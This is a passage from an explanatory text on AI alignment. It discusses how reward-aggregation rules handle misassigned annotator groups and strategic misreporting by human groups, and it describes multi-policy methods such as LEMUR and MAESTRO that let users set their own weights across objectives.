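| Smallest largest regret | Stir-fry | Omelette |

The omelette now seems to leave hobby cooks only 3.4 units below their favourite, when the true figure is 7. The minimum doesn't change here because both groups value the risotto at 9, but in other cases putting people in the wrong group could change which group looks worst off.

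A sum of the groups' rewards weighted by group size is the least sensitive to mistakes in assigning people to groups. If each group's reward is the average of its members' rewards, moving someone to another group moves their reward between two terms without changing the total. A Bradley-Terry fit only approximates this average, and it can be far off when members of a group have opposite preferences.

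With soft assignment, an annotator whose group is uncertain counts partly towards each group, which limits the error any one person can cause. It doesn't help when a group is only an artifact of the algorithm. Before using a worst-case rule, a developer should therefore check that the algorithm finds each group again from different starting points, and that each group is large enough to have a reliable reward. It also helps to resample the annotators and recalculate which policy the rule chooses, since a policy chosen in only some of the samples depends on uncertain groupings.

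### Groups may misreport their preferences

All these rules can give people a reason to answer strategically. According to Zhong and colleagues' summary of 2025 work by Kleine Buening and colleagues, even pessimistic welfare optimisation need not be strategyproof, meaning that a group may do better by misreporting its preferences than by answering honestly. Encouraging honest answers also trades off against serving the groups as well as possible.

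In the recipe example, hobby cooks could triple their reported rewards. The sum would then pick the risotto instead of the omelette, and their true reward would rise from 2 to 9. Under the egalitarian rule, parents could claim that the curry and the risotto are worth only 4 to them. The rule would then pick the stir-fry, and their true reward would rise from 9 to 16. Under the regret rule, hobby cooks could report 15 instead of 9 for the risotto, and the choice would move from the stir-fry to the curry, which they prefer.

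People who compare pairs of answers can't state how strongly they prefer one, but they can exaggerate their preference by choosing that answer more consistently. In the Bradley-Terry model, someone who prefers an answer by 1 unit picks it 73% of the time. If they deliberately pick it 98% of the time, their estimated preference will be about 4 units.

Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, survey research on truthful reporting and on weighting people's answers to discourage manipulation. They also discuss welfare-based and group-robust methods, including those of Ramesh, Chidambaram, and Xiong and Singh. These methods can keep one group from dominating, but Cai and colleagues stress that both the methods' behaviour and the incentives to misreport depend strongly on the chosen welfare function.

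### Offering several policies

If the website can show each reader a different recipe, it doesn't need to compare the groups' rewards. It can show parents the omelette and hobby cooks the risotto, so both get their favourite. LEMUR, the robotics method of Adikari and colleagues, similarly outputs a set of policies, and each person picks the one that suits them best. Each policy has its own weights on the teachers' rewards. These weights start out spread across the possible combinations, and the algorithm adjusts them during training to cover the range of useful trade-offs.

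A set of policies helps only when people can use different ones. Members of a household may have to share one robot, and a chatbot's answer can harm people who had no part in choosing the policy. The developer still decides which trade-offs the set covers. If there are few policies and many groups, some people may find none that suits them.

Keeping a separate language model for every set of weights takes a lot of storage. One alternative is to train one model per objective and average the models' parameters or next-word predictions. Another is to train a single model that takes the weights as part of its instructions. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) does this with a method called MAESTRO. A user might ask for a weight of 80% on harmlessness and 20% on helpfulness, and can change the percentages without retraining the model.

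Choosing which weights to train on is difficult. Lee and colleagues found that training mostly on balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, the same approach left the model with a narrow range of trade-offs, and training on more extreme weights restored a wider range. MAESTRO therefore adjusts the mix of weights during training, moving towards those for which the current model earns the least reward. This resembles how Ramesh and colleagues change group weights, but MAESTRO targets the worst-case weighting of objectives rather than the worst-case group of people.

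In tests with up to three objectives, MAESTRO offered the best range of trade-offs on most tasks. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half as many as the next most efficient method and about a tenth as many as training a model for each set of weights. But its objective is based on reward rather than regret, so it may concentrate on weights for which no policy could do well.

A model that lets users set the weight on each objective can serve even a group that nobody identified in advance, as long as the group shares those objectives and its members can state their weights. If a group has a different idea of what is harmful, no choice of weights will give its members the answers they want.
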